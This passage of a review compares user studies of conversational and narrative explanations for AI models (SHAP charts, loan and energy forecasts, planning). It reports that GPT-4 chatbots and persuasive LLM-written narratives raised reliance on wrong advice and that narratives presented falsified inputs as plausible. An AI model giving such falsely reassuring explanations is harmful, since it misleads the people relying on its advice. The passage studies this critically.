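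Everyone practised on two applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it several questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. The correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option for all ten.

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Full system |
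|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences on unanswerable questions were significant. People with only the chart were no better at recognising its limits than someone choosing at random, who would have got about 28% of the unanswerable SHAP questions right. Even with the full system, people gave a definite answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

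### Testing the result

With the full system, participants' accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.8 points for SHAP and 13.4 for ICE. "Cannot tell" was the wrong answer to these questions, so learning to give it whenever they were unsure would have lowered their accuracy and cannot fully explain their improvement.

The SHAP figures also put an upper limit on how often people chose "cannot tell" for answerable questions. With only the chart, they chose it for 28.7% of unanswerable questions and at most 32.4% of answerable ones, so they may not have been distinguishing between the two at all. With the full system, they chose it for 65.7% of unanswerable questions and at most 19.6% of answerable ones.

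Narrower learning could still explain the scores. The quiz used only five types of question, and a SHAP chart contains the answers to two of them. Someone who memorised which two would score perfectly without understanding why. That knowledge would be useful, but it might not help with a new type of question, such as whether paying off a card would make someone more likely to repay a loan.

The chatbot groups also had two advantages that had little to do with conversation. Their instructions were to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and the sample questions closely resembled the quiz, especially one about whether the chart ranked features for this applicant or for all applicants. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people without a chatbot. Some of their gain over that group probably came from coaching and practice.

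The comparison between the two chatbots is more convincing. Both groups got the same kind of instructions, asked about the same number of questions (11.4 and 12.1 on average) and took almost the same time, but the group using the full system did better on unanswerable questions, by 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. Seeing an explanation that does answer a question apparently helps people understand why the original one doesn't.

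The experiment had no group with an ordinary conversational explainer. Xuan and colleagues left it out because it had already failed in the interviews, but nine interviews can't show how much it would have raised the scores of 50 people. No group got a printed list of each chart's limits either, which would be much cheaper than a chatbot. So the results support disclosing limits and pointing people to a better explanation, but they don't show that either has to happen in conversation.

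The study doesn't show whether people would remember the limits a week later, because they took the quiz straight after practising. Most knew little about AI, so the results may not carry over to data scientists, who make different mistakes with SHAP.

Participants also rated the SHAP chart as less detailed when the chatbot only disclosed the chart's limits than when they had no chatbot. This effect disappeared with the full system, which participants found more useful than the disclosure-only version.

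### A chatbot against a dashboard

Recognising a chart's limits doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and Xuan and colleagues didn't ask participants to make any. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They made each decision alone first, then could change it after seeing the recommendation of a model that was right 70% of the time.

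One group saw only the recommendation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a what-if tool. Three more groups got the same five kinds, each through a different chatbot. The basic chatbot offered questions as buttons. The evaluative chatbot, based on Miller's evaluative AI, also compared the model's reasons with the three features the participant had relied on. The third chatbot used GPT-4 and accepted any question.

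| | Recommendation only | Dashboard | Basic chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong decision to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right decision against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
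| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Explanations in every format made people follow the model more. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group was less accurate than the model alone. People with any kind of explanation were much more likely to abandon a correct decision when the model was wrong. They did this significantly more often with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard, although they spent nearly twice as long with the chatbot.

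He and colleagues found no significant difference between the dashboard and the basic or evaluative chatbot in trust or in how well people thought they understood the system. The paper's abstract reports that the conversational interface improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but these tests do not support that claim. On the part of the trust questionnaire about whether the system was understandable and predictable, people with explanations gave higher ratings than people without, but the format of the explanations made no significant difference.

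Users of the GPT-4 chatbot also did worst on the study's objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features people said they had relied on with the top of the SHAP ranking. The measure is imperfect because a loan officer could know exactly which features the model relied on and have good reasons to rely on others.

Two features of the design make the over-reliance figures less certain. The model was wrong about three applicants in ten, so each person had at most three chances to resist bad advice, and He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their registered plan. Still, the general rise in over-reliance is hard to dismiss because it appeared in all four groups with explanations.

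### What people learn from asking questions

Two other experiments tested what people had learned after a conversation and reached different results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, recruited 60 people from fields such as business, psychology and biology. Participants saw photographs that three image classifiers had labelled identically, with an attribution map for each classifier. They had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on other images, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

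They then spent about 15 minutes in one of three ways before trying again. Some questioned a language model that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations, some questioned the untrained version of it, and the rest reread the material. Averaged over the four attribution methods in the study, the results were:

| Correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% |
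| Untrained chatbot | 46% | 54% |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% |

The trained chatbot's advantage was significant overall. For SHAP alone, accuracy with the chatbot rose from 48% to 80%, but that group had only five people. People who used the chatbot also felt that they understood the explanations better and trusted them more.

However, the test may have rewarded over-reading. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible-looking map, so participants could score well by trusting the classifier whose map looked most reasonable. They acknowledge that maps don't always reflect how a classifier works or help people choose between classifiers. In the experiments on planted faults, maps for sound models often highlighted a tag that the models ignored. Someone who had learned from this chatbot to trust sensible-looking maps could easily have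 rejected a sound model in those experiments.

The other experiment, reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), used a harder test and found no benefit from conversation. The researchers trained a readable model, similar to the GAMs described earlier, to predict hourly bicycle rentals. They gave it too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. All 42 participants could see plots of each feature's contribution. Half could also question a chatbot connected to the model, and the other half had a page of questions and answers on the same topics.

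After practising on 16 cases, participants lost access to both kinds of help and made new predictions. They then answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| | Chatbot | Written Q&A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions about how the model works (guessing: 20%) | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about where it goes wrong (guessing: 17%) | 34% | 31% |
| Average error of their own predictions (model: 120.6 rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |

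Both groups predicted rentals better than the flawed model, but no difference between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, but a pilot of 42 people is too small to justify that confidence. Their figures imply a 95% interval for the difference in understanding that runs roughly from 9 points in favour of the written page to 15 in favour of the chatbot. The pilot also had no group without help, so it can't show whether the page or the chatbot helped at all.

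### Turning attributions into stories

Researchers can test the effect of fluent prose, one of a chatbot's main attractions, without conversation by studying the narratives that language models write from SHAP values. *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026) examined such narratives about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and concluded that they act as "trust heuristics", cues that make a forecast seem reliable, rather than as aids to decisions.

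The judges in this study were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives. They made 2,730 judgements across five tests. Except where noted, they had the input data and SHAP values whether or not they saw a narrative:

| Correct judgements | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---:|---:|
| How large is the forecast's error? | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same question in a second test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
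| How would the forecast respond to a changed input? | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| How large is a new forecast's error, after five examples with or without narratives? | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Is a forecast from falsified inputs unreliable? | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was significant. The researchers had made the past consumption figures implausible for the season. The narratives described the resulting SHAP values as if they made sense, and the judges then missed even more of the bad forecasts.

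The second test also included a placebo, a narrative written about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the placebo. The paper presents this as evidence that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The averages are consistent with that, but the increases are tiny, and the increase with the placebo fell just short of statistical significance. In the first test, adding a narrative to the same data did not significantly raise confidence. The result for falsified inputs is stronger evidence of false reassurance, but it was measured in two older language models, and people may respond differently.

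An experiment with people found a similar pattern for another kind of narrative. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or students' results with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw them followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote each explanation along with its own prediction, without SHAP values, so the study is evidence about fluent text in general.

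*From Text to Trust* (2025) also found no significant change in accuracy when a language model's written analysis accompanied a recommendation about someone's income or risk of reoffending. Unlike Marusich and colleagues, it found no significant change in reliance either.

Prose can still help people understand an attribution. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier work by Martens and colleagues, in which general readers found narratives more convincing than plain SHAP output 93% of the time. Their measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but how often they agreed with its decisions did not change.

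### Free questions against fixed ones

A chatbot may have less effect if people can already choose from a good list of questions. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues tested this in a March 2026 study, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, using a task that did not involve attributions. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 goals, such as cooking dinner or taking the children to a match. The goals could not all fit into one plan. Each was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27.

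Both groups could ask why a goal was impossible or what they would have to give up to achieve it. One group picked from fixed questions and got template answers. The other could type anything to a language model, which passed the question to the same planning software and put its answer into ordinary words.

The average scores were 20.8 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions scored higher, but this may be because more motivated people did both.

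Many participants made little use of the freedom to ask anything. People in a pilot had struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added suggested questions, which made up 62% of those asked in the main study. At least half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

### Where the results conflict

The experiments reach different verdicts on conversation partly because they measured different things:

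| Measure | Conversation did better | No significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Fouilhé and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| Comprehension | Xuan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues, Kruschel and colleagues |
| Recognition of limits | Xuan and colleagues | – |
| Accuracy of decisions or predictions | – | He and colleagues, Kruschel and colleagues, Fouilhé and colleagues |

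The studies' results conflict most clearly on comprehension, and differences in the comparison groups may explain why. Zhang and colleagues compared using their chatbot with rereading the same page, and the chart-only group in Xuan and colleagues' experiment had no source of information about the chart's limits. In both studies, people with a chatbot could learn things that the others couldn't. He and colleagues put the same five kinds of explanation in the dashboard and the chatbots, and Kruschel and colleagues wrote a page that covered the chatbot's topics. In these two studies, where the groups had similar information, conversation had no measurable advantage. The benefit in the first two studies may therefore have come from the information rather than the conversation.

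TalkToModel's users did much better than people with a dashboard, but they could copy its replies during the test. Xuan et al. and Kruschel et al. removed the chatbot before testing people, which better measures what they learned. For a loan officer who always has the system available, finding answers quickly may matter more than learning.

The results for language-model chatbots also differ. People deferred to wrong advice more with the GPT-4 chatbot than with a dashboard, while the Explanation Navigator made people more cautious about what a chart can show. This may be because the GPT-4 chatbot elaborated on explanations of a recommendation, while the Navigator was meant to point out what an explanation leaves out. But the two studies also used different language models, tasks and tests, so they can't confirm this. Xuan and colleagues did not give people wrong advice to resist, and He and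 colleagues did not test whether people recognised the limits of an explanation. It is therefore still unknown whether learning what a chart can't show helps people reject a wrong recommendation.
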